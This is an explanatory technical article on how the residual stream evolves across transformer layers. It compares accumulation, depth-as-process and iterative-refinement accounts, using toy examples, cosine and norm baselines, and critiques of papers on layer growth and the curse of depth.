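# Residual-stream geometry in transformers: accumulation, signal or refinement across layers

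## The residual stream and three accounts of what happens along it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each piece of text in its input, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream.

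A model with 32 layers produces 33 versions of the residual-stream vector at each position, counting the one that enters the first layer. Researchers interpret this sequence as a growing sum of separate contributions, a process in which depth acts like time, or an estimate that improves until it settles. These accounts lead to different predictions about measurable properties, such as the lengths and directions of the added vectors. But addition alone produces some of the predicted patterns, whatever the layers compute.

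### From text to vectors and back

Text enters as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding is a table with one vector per vocabulary entry, and looking up a token gives its starting vector h_0. This vector has d numbers in it, and d is the model's width. (Some models also add a vector that encodes the token's position.)

Each layer then has two parts, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines step by step. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to give a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. In a model that generates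 text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width d.

In a pre-norm transformer, the standard design, both parts work from a normalised copy of the stream. The usual normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then scales each entry by a learned weight. A stream twice as long in the same direction therefore gives the same copy. The output goes back onto the original, unnormalised stream. For one token position and layers l = 1 to L:

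a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_(l−1)))

m_l = MLP_l(Norm(h_(l−1) + a_l))

Δ_l = a_l + m_l

h_l = h_(l−1) + Δ_l

(Attention also takes in the normalised states of earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) Here h_l is the state after layer l and Δ_l is the update that layer l adds. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, define a layer's contribution in the same way, as the difference between two consecutive states, so anyone who saves the states gets the updates by subtraction. Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives the unrolled sum:

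h_L = h_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_L

After the last layer, the model normalises h_L once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary entry. This gives a score for every possible next token. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the predicted distribution as softmax(W_U · Norm(h_L)).

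The unrolled sum is exact even for a network with random weights, so we can't learn anything from it alone about what training produced. Its later terms also depend on earlier ones. Layer 5 computes Δ_5 from h_4, which contains Δ_2, so removing Δ_2 would generally change every later term.

Papers count layers differently. *Depth Memory* (2026) treats each attention part and each MLP as a separate layer, so a network of B blocks has 2B layers; here, one layer is the pair. The equations above do not describe some recent designs that do not use the plain sum. In the family that *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on, each part of a layer takes as input a weighted mixture of the embedding and earlier outputs, with weights that depend on learned parameters.

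### A toy stream

In an invented example, a transformer has three layers and a residual stream of width three. The embedding is h_0 = (3, 0, 0). Layer 1 adds (0, 4, 0), so the state becomes (3, 4, 0).

In layer 2 the attention part receives a normalised copy of (3, 4, 0), which is about (1.04, 1.39, 0) if the learned weights are all one, and returns (0, 0, 6). The MLP then receives a normalised copy of (3, 4, 6) and returns (0, −2, 0). The two outputs add up to Δ_2 = (0, −2, 6), so the state becomes (3, 2, 6). Layer 3 adds (1, 2, 1), and the stream ends at (4, 4, 7).

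The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the four states have lengths 3, 5, 7 and 9. The relative update size is the length of an update divided by the length of the state it is added to. Cosine similarity, the usual measure for comparing directions, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

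| Layer l | Update Δ_l | State h_l | Length of h_l | Relative update size | Cosine of Δ_l with h_(l−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | – | – |
| 1 | (0, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −2, 6) | (3, 2, 6) | 7 | 1.26 | −0.25 |
| 3 | (1, 2, 1) | (4, 4, 7) | 9 | 0.35 | 0.76 |

Csordás and colleagues read a cosine of zero in the last column as the layer writing something new, a positive cosine as it strengthening what is there, and a negative cosine as it erasing what is there. They warn that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, which blurs this reading, and that the cosine does not reveal new material when a layer erases and writes at once. Layer 2 of the toy does both. Its erasing part alone, (0, −2, 0), has a cosine of −0.8 with the state. The layer also writes 6 into the empty third coordinate, but this only moves the cosine to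 −0.25.

The cosine between two updates measures something different from the cosine between two states, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) therefore separate the two in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. In the toy example, the updates Δ_2 and Δ_3 are nearly unrelated, with a cosine of 0.13. The states h_2 and h_3 still have a cosine of 0.98, because h_3 is h_2 plus a fairly short vector.

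### What counts as a large cosine

The cosine between Δ_1 and Δ_2 in the toy is −0.32. In three dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is spread evenly between −1 and 1, as *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) illustrates, so about a third of random pairs would have a cosine of −0.32 or lower. In a space as wide as a language model's, random pairs would almost never have a cosine that low.

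The cosine between two random unit vectors u and v in d dimensions has standard deviation 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's coordinates sum to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is zero and the variance is 1/d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates the standard deviation for d = 384 as 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees either side of a right angle.

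At d = 4,096, the width of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. The toy's −0.32 would be about twenty standard deviations from the mean. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the same fact geometrically. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. By the book's bound, less than one part in fifty million of the volume of a ball of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions lies more than 0.1 from the equator.

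Two unrelated updates should therefore have a cosine very near zero, and even a modest value such as 0.1 needs an explanation. But this baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly over all d dimensions. If a model's updates are concentrated in a small part of the space, unrelated updates will have larger cosines by chance. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a second baseline alongside 1/√d, with both vectors drawn independently from the layers' actual outputs.

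### Three accounts of the sequence

In the **accumulation** account, each layer adds its own contribution, and the final state is the collection of them all. In the classic statement, by Elhage and colleagues, the stream does no processing itself and serves as a channel between layers. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Patrawala and colleagues dispute this account but make it testable. In their version, updates should have cosines near zero where layers add separate things and positive cosines where layers reinforce each other. The account requires no particular trend in update length, but *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the state grows as updates pile up, so each new update is smaller relative to it.

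**A structured process along depth.** On this account, the order of the states matters, as it does in a recording or an orbit. The most common version treats layers as steps in solving a differential equation numerically. Euler's method follows a smooth curve by repeatedly computing the velocity at the current point and taking a short straight step in that direction. If v is the velocity and depth runs from 0 to 1, layer l computes h_l = h_(l−1) + (1/L) · v(h_(l−1), l/L). *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes this view, in which the forward pass is a path through the space of states. *A one-step generation model with a Single-Layer Transformer* (2026) rewrites the 28 layers of an image-generating transformer as Euler steps of this form.

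Any stack of layers fits that formula if v is defined as L times the update. The account is informative only if v changes gradually, so that neighbouring updates point in similar directions and a model with twice the layers takes steps about half as long. Gahtan and colleagues use a looser version. They treat the states as a discrete-time process and measure how the similarity between states depends on the lag, the number of layers between them, without assuming smoothness. This version is much harder to refute because any regular relation between layers counts as structure, even a strict alternation.

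In the **refinement** account, successive layers improve one estimate. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed this before the transformer existed, in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, for image-recognition networks that also add each layer's output to a running state. They assume that each feature i has a final value A_i for a given input, and that its value a_i after each layer is a rough estimate of A_i whose error averages to zero over inputs: E[a_i − A_i] = 0. If this holds both before and after a layer, that layer's update must also average to zero over inputs. The spread of the errors should shrink with depth. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes refinement in language models as each layer slightly adjusting the stream to improve the prediction.

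In the strongest form of refinement, the state approaches a fixed point, which is a state that a map returns unchanged. This is easy to define when the same block is applied repeatedly. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) tracks the relative update size over repetitions of such a block, and a value near zero means that the block has almost stopped changing its input. A fixed point is harder to define in an ordinary transformer because each layer has different weights.

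| | Accumulation | Structured process | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update size | No trend of its own; falls relative to the state as the state grows | Changes gradually from layer to layer; shorter steps in deeper models | Shrinks toward zero, faster than growth of the state alone would make it shrink relative to the state |
| Update direction | Unrelated to other updates, or reinforcing them | Related to neighbouring updates in a regular way; nearly parallel to them if the path is smooth | Toward the final state; can reverse an earlier update that overshot |
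| Similarity of distant states | Falls with the lag, since the states have fewer terms in common | Follows the lag in a regular way; the two ends can lie far apart | Late states nearly identical; early ones rougher versions of the same thing |
| Reordering layers | Harmless where layers work separately, damaging where one needs another's output | Damaging, and more so the further a layer moves | Mild among layers that refine the same estimate |

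Some of these predictions do not distinguish accumulation from refinement. Relative update size falls under both. Distance from the final state also falls under both, since even mutually orthogonal updates bring the state closer to its endpoint at every step. The decrease in the toy example, from 8.12 to 7.07, 2.45 and 0, therefore does not by itself show refinement.

Evidence from reordering layers has a similar problem, because mild damage would also follow from another account. Some researchers regard residual networks as ensembles that implicitly average a huge number of shallow networks, each using only some of the layers. Greff and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how a layer can cope when its input changes with the choice of layers before it. They argue that a layer can cope if every layer's input is an estimate of the same features.

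The accounts can also be true together. Early layers might collect separate pieces of information while late ones refine a prediction, or one set of directions in the stream might keep a token's identity unchanged while the state settles along another set. Greff and colleagues propose that refinement happens only within groups of consecutive layers, which they call stages, and that the network moves to a new level of representation between stages. A transformer keeps the same width throughout and has no visible boundaries between stages, so if it does work in stages, finding them requires measurement.

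## What follows from adding, and what does not

The accumulation account starts from the matrix multiplications at the beginning and end of each layer, which Elhage and colleagues call reading from the stream and writing to it. Both are linear, so applying one to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results: W(u + v) = Wu + Wv. When layer 12 reads a state made of the embedding and eleven updates, the result is a sum of twelve parts.

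Because each layer adds its output to the stream, any two layers are directly connected. If layer 3 writes with the matrix W_O and layer 20 reads with the matrix W_I, the product W_I·W_O carries layer 3's result directly into layer 20, regardless of the layers between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. They also point out that the outputs of different layers can stay separate in the stream. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and have their outputs added together. Each head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that can have tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write in directions that do not overlap.

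### Splitting the score

The final score is also a linear reading of the stream. Let w_t be the row of W_U for token t, and let r be the root mean square of the entries of h_L. If we multiply the normalisation's learned weights into w_t beforehand, the score is

score_t = (w_t·h_0 + w_t·Δ_1 + … + w_t·Δ_L) / r

Each term in the bracket is one component's direct contribution to the score. The toy stream from the previous section ended at (4, 4, 7). Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A with the row (1, 0, 1) and B with the row (0, 2, 0).

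| Component | Vector added | Term for A | Term for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Layer 1 | (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| Layer 2, attention | (0, 0, 6) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Layer 2, MLP | (0, −2, 0) | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Layer 3 | (1, 2, 1) | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Sum | (4, 4, 7) | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Sum divided by r = 5.20 | | 2.12 | 1.54 | 0.58 |

The softmax turns A's lead of 0.58 into a probability of 64%. Layer 1 pushes most strongly toward B, but layer 2 reverses the outcome because its attention adds support for A and its MLP removes half of what layer 1 wrote for B.

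Elhage and colleagues split the score further in two-layer transformers without MLPs. They record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in the next. Every head is then a linear map, and the score becomes a sum over routes from the input tokens to the output. One route passes through no head, others pass through a single head, and the longest pass through a head in layer 1 and then a head in layer 2.

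### A stream in which nothing is overwritten

The additive view fits best where people choose the weights by hand. Yang and colleagues note that designers of such transformers typically let each layer write only into entries that are still zero, when the residual stream is wide enough. The result resembles a straight-line program, a list of instructions without loops, in which each variable gets its value once and every later instruction can use it.

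One of their examples checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. It uses two layers, no normalisation and four entries per position:

1. The embedding puts +1 in the first entry for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one.
2. Attention in layer 1 averages this entry over the current and all earlier positions and writes the average into the second entry. A negative average means that too many brackets have closed so far.
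3. The MLP in layer 1 writes the size of any negative average into the third entry, and otherwise leaves it at zero.
4. Attention in layer 2 averages the third entry over the positions so far and writes the result into the fourth.

The string is balanced if the second and fourth entries are both zero at the last position. For the unbalanced string "())", the vector at the last position develops like this:

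(−1, 0, 0, 0) → (−1, −1/3, 0, 0) → (−1, −1/3, 1/3, 0) → (−1, −1/3, 1/3, 1/9)

The final state still contains every intermediate result. The two layers' updates are at right angles to each other and to the embedding, as the accumulation account predicts for layers that add separate things. The relative update size falls from 0.47 to 0.10 even though neither layer improves an earlier estimate. Layer 2 writes a small number because the average it takes includes two zeros.

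Another recipe in the same collection, for brackets nested at most two deep, does overwrite entries. Attention copies the neighbouring brackets into two scratch entries. The MLP uses them to determine whether a bracket has been matched, writes the result to an entry that previously held a 1, and resets both scratch entries to zero.

### The sum is an identity

Overwriting is no problem for the unrolled sum, because any sequence of vectors satisfies it:

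x_L = x_0 + (x_1 − x_0) + (x_2 − x_1) + … + (x_L − x_(L−1))

Everything on the right except x_L cancels. The equation therefore also holds for a network without skip connections, in which each layer replaces its input with something new, and even for vectors drawn at random.

If each layer replaced the state completely, the successive states x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on would resemble unrelated random vectors. Suppose they all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly are. Each update, such as x_2 − x_1, then has length √2. The dot product of x_2 − x_1 with x_1 is −1, so the cosine between an update and the state before it is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The dot product of x_2 − x_1 with x_3 − x_2 is also −1, so neighbouring updates have a cosine of −0.5. The final state would still equal the first state plus the sum of the updates, but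 these cosines would fail the accumulation account's test, which requires values near zero or above.

A transformer's sum contains more information than this bookkeeping. Each Δ_l is the actual output of particular weights, so a term in the score belongs to a component that someone can inspect or switch off. But the architecture does not prevent the component from altering earlier content. Yang and colleagues construct an MLP that cancels its own skip connection. With ReLU(a) = max(0, a), the identity ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a holds for every number a. An MLP with 2d extra hidden neurons can use this identity to output f(x) − x, and adding that output to x gives just f(x).

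Normalisation, which that construction also omits, makes exact erasure harder. A pre-norm MLP returns the same update for h and 2h, so it can completely cancel at most one of them. To erase a state exactly, the model would have to keep the state's length predictable.

So the accumulation account needs claims about trained models that don't follow from the equation. Components must read the stream linearly, what they write must persist, and it must make sense to judge each contribution separately.

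### What normalisation does to a linear reading

Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their main equations and discuss it in an appendix. Their models use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their spread, and then applies learned weights and a learned bias. Every step except the division is a fixed map that they can merge into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the whole state, and therefore on every term in the sum.

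In the toy stream, which uses RMSNorm, the embedding puts a 3 into the first coordinate, and layers 1 and 2 don't change it. Layer 1 receives this 3 as 1.73, layer 2 as 1.04 and layer 3 as 0.74, because the rest of the vector grows between layers. The content stays in the stream, but later layers receive it at a smaller scale unless their weights compensate. How much this matters depends on how fast the stream vector's length grows.

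Within one reading, all terms share the same divisor, so they keep their proportions. Comparisons between readings are less safe. Elhage and colleagues warn that paths through different sets of layers are hard to compare, because each path is scaled by different divisors. They suggest training transformers with batch normalisation instead, which uses a fixed mean and spread after training and so could be merged completely into the weights.

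The divisor also complicates the table of scores above. Removing layer 3 raises A's lead from 0.58 to 1.24, because the stream then ends at (3, 2, 6), the divisor falls to 4.04, and the lead becomes 5/4.04. Layer 3's term is −2, or −0.38 after the original division, so subtracting the term alone would give a lead of 0.96. The actual increase is more than one and a half times what the term suggests, even though there are no later layers for the removal to affect.

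Linear reading is only the first step inside a component. The outputs of the softmax in attention and the nonlinear function in the MLP do not split into one part per earlier layer.

### Whether written content persists

Trained models have far less room in the stream than the hand-built bracket checker, which had a free entry for every result. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the 25 MLPs that have written to the stream together have 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, and the 25 that have yet to read from it have as many again.

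Elhage and colleagues suspect that some components clear space in the residual stream by deleting information. In some MLP neurons, the output weights point almost opposite to the input weights, so a neuron that detects a direction in the stream also subtracts it. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and write back a negative version of what they read. Elhage and colleagues call these observations hints, and add that such components might delete information only in certain cases. How often this happens on real text can't be determined from the weights alone, but Patrawala and colleagues have since measured cancellation between the outputs of adjacent layers.

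Cancellation makes the split of the score harder to interpret. In the toy example, layer 1's term for B is 8 even though layer 2 removes half of it. If layer 2 had removed all of it, the table would still list 8 for layer 1, with −8 for layer 2. A large term is therefore poor evidence that a component shaped the final answer, unless one also checks whether later terms offset it.

### Why contributions do not separate

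Removing layer 3 from the toy was simple because nothing came after it. Removing an earlier layer might also change every later update. A one-dimensional example shows why no formula can divide the credit cleanly. Suppose the stream starts at 3, layer 1 adds 2, and layer 2 adds max(0, x − 4), where x is the current value. Layer 2 receives 5 and adds 1. It would have added nothing if it had received only the 3 or only the 2. The extra 1 depends on the two values together, so assigning it to the embedding, layer 1 or layer 2 is a matter of convention.

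Elhage and colleagues tested how much such interactions matter in one of their two-layer models without MLPs. They first saved the attention weights, then ran the model with those weights fixed and every head's output kept out of the stream. Each head could therefore read only the embedding, and they saved what it would have written. In the next run they added these saved outputs to the stream, which allowed routes through one head. Repeating the process allowed routes through two heads. The drop in prediction error from one run to the next measures how much the longer routes contribute.

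Routes through two heads turned out to add little, which looks like good news for judging heads one at a time. But the test held the attention weights at their original values, and those depend on layer 1 too. The most important heads in layer 2 are induction heads. They look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. To find the right place, they rely on a head in layer 1 that has marked each position with the token before it. That head matters because of where it makes others look, and its own term in the score does not reveal this. (Elhage and colleagues later found a software error that had hidden some further connections of this kind in the same model.)

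Models with MLPs are even harder to expand into routes. Fixing the attention weights makes a head linear, but the MLP is still nonlinear, so the expansion stops there. Elhage and colleagues call their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness, and MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Residual networks as ensembles

The idea that the parts of a residual network barely depend on each other is older than the transformer. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied residual networks for image recognition. The signal can go through or skip each block, so n blocks give 2^n paths. Veit and colleagues proposed that these paths behave like an ensemble, a group of networks whose averaged predictions barely worsen when a few members are removed, though they did not claim that the paths are strictly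 an ensemble.

Their main evidence came from damaging trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they deleted single blocks from a network with 54 of them. Performance barely changed, except at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer from a conventional 15-layer network without skip connections reduced it to guessing. Error also rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped more pairs of blocks. With ten blocks gone, the error rate was around 20%, and with twenty gone, performance dropped severely. Veit and colleagues describe the loss up to ten blocks as slight, but the intact network's error rate was 6.1%, so it had roughly tripled. (They put the surviving share of paths at about a millionth. It is 2^44 out of 2^54, or about a thousandth.)

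A second line of evidence came from training. Most paths in the 54-block network pass through 19 to 35 blocks. The gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights, shrinks roughly exponentially with each block on a path. Taking both path counts and gradient sizes into account, Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so that training used mostly short paths. Its error rate was 5.96%, statistically no different from the full network's.

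Follow-up work tried to build on this by trading depth for width. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) put several blocks side by side in each layer and kept the number of parameters at 1.7 million. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten parallel blocks per layer had an error rate of 6.42%, about the same as two 110-layer networks (6.37% and 6.61%). An 8-layer version with 23 parallel blocks did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth still helped. The paper presents the 14-layer result as support for the ensemble view. The result shows that a task of this size doesn't need 110 layers, but a shallow network's success is weak evidence about how a deep one works. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes further attempts to formalize the ensemble idea.

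The deletion results have other explanations. Each block responds to the sum of everything before it as a whole, so a path in this picture does not run as a separate network. Deleting a block may do little harm because later blocks refine shared estimates, as Greff and colleagues argue, or because each update is small compared with the state, so removing one barely changes the input to later blocks.

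Deleting a layer from a pre-norm transformer also changes the divisor used to normalise every later reading of the residual stream, including the one that produces the final score. By contrast, the blocks in Veit and colleagues' CIFAR-10 image network begin with batch normalisation, whose divisors normally stay fixed after training.

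## How the stream's length grows and later updates shrink beside it

In most transformers the residual stream gets longer from layer to layer, and a late update is usually short compared with the state it is added to. Addition alone can produce both patterns, so they don't by themselves show that late layers do little.

### The orthogonal-update baseline

Imagine a stack that starts from h_0 = 0 and whose updates all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The squared length of a state is its dot product with itself:

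‖h_l‖² = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_l) · (Δ_1 + … + Δ_l) = l

If every layer adds a vector of length 1 that is orthogonal to all earlier updates, the dot product of any two different updates is 0, and that of each update with itself is 1. The squared length of the state after layer l is the sum of these products, which is l. The state therefore has length √l, and the next update has a relative size of 1/√l. This is 1 for the second layer, 0.25 for the seventeenth and 0.18 for the thirty-second, although the updates themselves stay the same length.

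The states also come to resemble one another. If i is smaller than j, then h_j is h_i plus updates at right angles to it, so the dot product of the two states is i. Dividing by their lengths gives

cos(h_i, h_j) = i / (√i · √j) = √(i/j)

States 16 and 32 have a cosine of 0.71, and states 31 and 32 have a cosine of 0.98.

Other assumptions about the updates give very different growth. If all the updates point the same way, their lengths add, and the state after layer l has length l. Suppose instead that the starting state is nonzero and each update is at right angles to the current stream, with a length that is a fixed fraction r of the stream's. By Pythagoras' theorem, each layer then multiplies the stream's length by √(1 + r²). With r = 0.3, the stream becomes about four times as long over 32 layers.

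| | Equal updates at right angles | Equal updates in one direction | Updates at right angles, each a share r of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length after l layers | √l | l | (1 + r²)^(l/2) times the start |
| Relative size of the next update | 1/√l | 1/l | r |
| Cosine of states i and j | √(i/j) | 1 | (1 + r²)^(−(j−i)/2) |
| Length after 32 layers | 5.7 | 32 | 4.0 times the start, for r = 0.3 |

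In the last column, the stream grows exponentially, but late layers are as strong as early ones because each update turns the stream by the same angle, about 17 degrees for r = 0.3. So a long stream doesn't by itself mean that late layers are weak.

If an update is r times as long as the stream and has cosine c with it, it multiplies the stream's squared length by 1 + r² + 2rc. Length growth of 4.5% per layer could therefore come from updates at right angles to the stream with 30% of its length, or from parallel updates with 4.5% of its length. We can't tell from length alone whether updates add new content or reinforce what is already there.

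### Growth in trained models

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, ending almost five times as long. Researchers noticed this in 2023 and found stretches of roughly exponential growth in several other models, although the length falls in parts of some models. The outputs of GPT-2 XL's attention and MLPs would be too short to produce this growth if they were at right angles to the stream, so they must point partly along it.

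Exponential growth requires later layers to have larger weights. A pre-norm layer receives an input of fixed length, so if all layers had weights of similar size, no update could exceed a fixed length, and the stream's length could grow at most linearly with depth. The weights of GPT-2 XL fit this explanation. Its attention matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as attention's outputs, and many of its later MLPs return longer outputs than earlier ones even for random inputs of equal length.

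It is less clear why training produces larger outputs. Normalisation makes exact erasure difficult, so it may be easier for a layer to drown out old content with longer new content. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a version of this argument based on the baseline above. After L independent updates of length 1, the stream has an expected squared length of L, so the next layer needs an output of length about √L to overwrite it. If every layer's output matched the stream's length in this way, the stream would grow by √2 per layer, or more than 65,000-fold over 32 layers. The measured growth in GPT-2 XL is far below that, so its typical layer can adjust the stream but not replace it.

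Csordás and colleagues use weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights toward zero, to explain why late layers end up weak. Before training, all layers' outputs have the same expected length, so later ones are smaller relative to the accumulated sum. Training could compensate by enlarging the later weights, but weight decay discourages this. Many training set-ups exempt the learned scale factors inside the normalisation from weight decay, so these factors can enlarge the outputs without penalty. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that they probably produce most of the growth in outputs.

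In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' outputs grow more slowly than the stream, so they only partly compensate for its growth, and the size of updates relative to the stream drops around the middle of the network.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame pre-norm for the weakness of late layers. Their explanation concerns a layer's Jacobian, the matrix that says how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. For one part of a pre-norm layer, written f, it is

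I + J_f · J_Norm

The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection, J_f is the Jacobian of attention or the MLP, and J_Norm is the Jacobian of the normalisation. Doubling the length of a state halves J_Norm, because a change of the same absolute size turns the state only half as far. If J_f doesn't grow to compensate, a layer passes small changes to a very long state through almost untouched. Sun and colleagues plotted the Jacobians of Llama 2 7B's layers and found that they approach the identity with depth.

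Their theory of the growth is less convincing. Their lemma only places the growth in the variance of the stream's entries (the squared length divided by d, if the mean is zero) somewhere between linear and exponential, yet they say it is exponential. In the lemma's recursion, each layer multiplies the variance σ² by about 1 + 1/σ, which adds about σ to it. So σ rises by about one half per layer, and the variance grows roughly as the square of depth. The gradient bound also treats the layers' own response as constant, but exponential growth would need larger weights in later layers.

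#### Evidence from removing layers

Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3-8B, Llama 2 13B and DeepSeek-7B and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. Removing many of the layers beyond the eighteenth had little effect. In BERT-Large, an older model, removing late layers hurt performance on a reading-comprehension test more than removing earlier ones did. BERT-Large uses post-norm, which normalises the sum after each addition and so stops the stream from growing.

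These models differ in many other ways, so Sun and colleagues also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalise. The post-norm model depended most on its deeper layers, while removing almost any single layer after the first made little difference in the pre-norm model. This is much better evidence that normalisation affects how a model divides work between layers, though only at this small scale.

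Their other measure, angular distance, is the angle between two states divided by 180 degrees. In DeepSeek-7B it falls below 0.2 after layer 18, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a sign of redundancy. But in the orthogonal-update baseline, states 18 and 19 are 0.07 apart, and states 18 and 27 are slightly under 0.2 apart, so addition alone could make late states this similar. Likewise, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that final-layer variance rises when models of the same width get deeper, but a longer sum of unrelated updates would also have a larger variance. The paper's separate finding that deeper models make poorer use of their layers is more informative.

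#### Rescaling by depth

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. In their 12-layer, 130-million-parameter model, variance in the last layer reached about 175 during training without the change and about 25 with it. They report lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in every size of language model they tested. It fell from 26.73 to 25.76 at 130 million parameters and from 17.02 to 15.71 at 1 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell from 2.69 to 2.50. That model trained on only 20 billion tokens, about three per parameter, so the result is weak evidence about fully trained models.

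It is also unclear whether lower variance explains the gain. Scaled initialisation, an older method that starts some weights at smaller values, reduced perplexity to 26.04 in the 130-million-parameter model. This reduction was about 70% as large as the one from LayerNorm Scaling, yet the variance grew about as much as in the standard model.

The baseline gives another reason for doubt. If the change shortens update l to length 1/√l and nothing else adapts, the stream after 32 layers has length 2.0 instead of 5.7. But the last update is then 0.09 times as long as the stream, half the ratio without rescaling. Late updates therefore become smaller relative to the stream, unless training enlarges the weights that produce them.

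Sun and colleagues' formula for the gradient bound after rescaling doesn't support their argument that the bound grows without limit and so fewer layers become identity maps. The formula multiplies factors of the form 1 + A/(lσ_l) + B/(l²σ_l²). If σ_l grows at least as fast as √l, as they assume, the terms after the 1 have a finite sum over all layers, so the product stays finite.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether LayerNorm Scaling makes late layers more useful. In Sun and colleagues' 130-million-parameter model, removing late layers did more damage when LayerNorm Scaling was used, which suggests that those layers had become more important. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no such benefit in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, using three measures of depth use. In those models, LayerNorm Scaling concentrated computation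 in earlier layers. It can evidently improve prediction without making late layers more useful. Growing a model during training, by starting with a shallow network and adding layers, did increase the use of later layers.

In *Write Back the Δ*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) fed states back into earlier layers of four frozen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. As a control, they fed a layer's state back into the same layer. By their formula, this lengthens the state by 5 to 20% without changing its direction, so later updates of unchanged length are smaller relative to it. Perplexity rose by only 0.1 to 1.1%. The experiment had a different purpose, but this control suggests that moderate lengthening does little harm in a trained model. It did not test the much larger growth that builds up during training.

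### The very long state at the first token

Averages over tokens can mislead because many models develop one state that is far longer than the rest. It is usually at position 0, which often holds a beginning-of-sequence token. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured this state in models from several families in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. Its length typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. In Pythia 410M, the jump came at layer 5 regardless of the input text.

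Position 0 has no earlier positions to attend to, so if the first token is always the same, the state at position 0 is the same for every text. The model could therefore learn to cancel that state later, which is much harder to do with the states of ordinary tokens.

Another effect in the same layers is the attention sink, in which many heads put much of their attention weight on position 0. A head's weights must sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. The value vector at position 0 is close to zero, so a head that attends there adds almost nothing to the stream.

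The other effect is the compression valley, in which a few directions hold most of the squared length of all the token states in a text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one very long state is enough to cause it. Let M be the squared length of the first state, and let R be the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The direction of the first state captures all of M. It also captures a fraction α of R, which depends on how closely the other states align with it. The best single direction must capture at least as much:

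largest share ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

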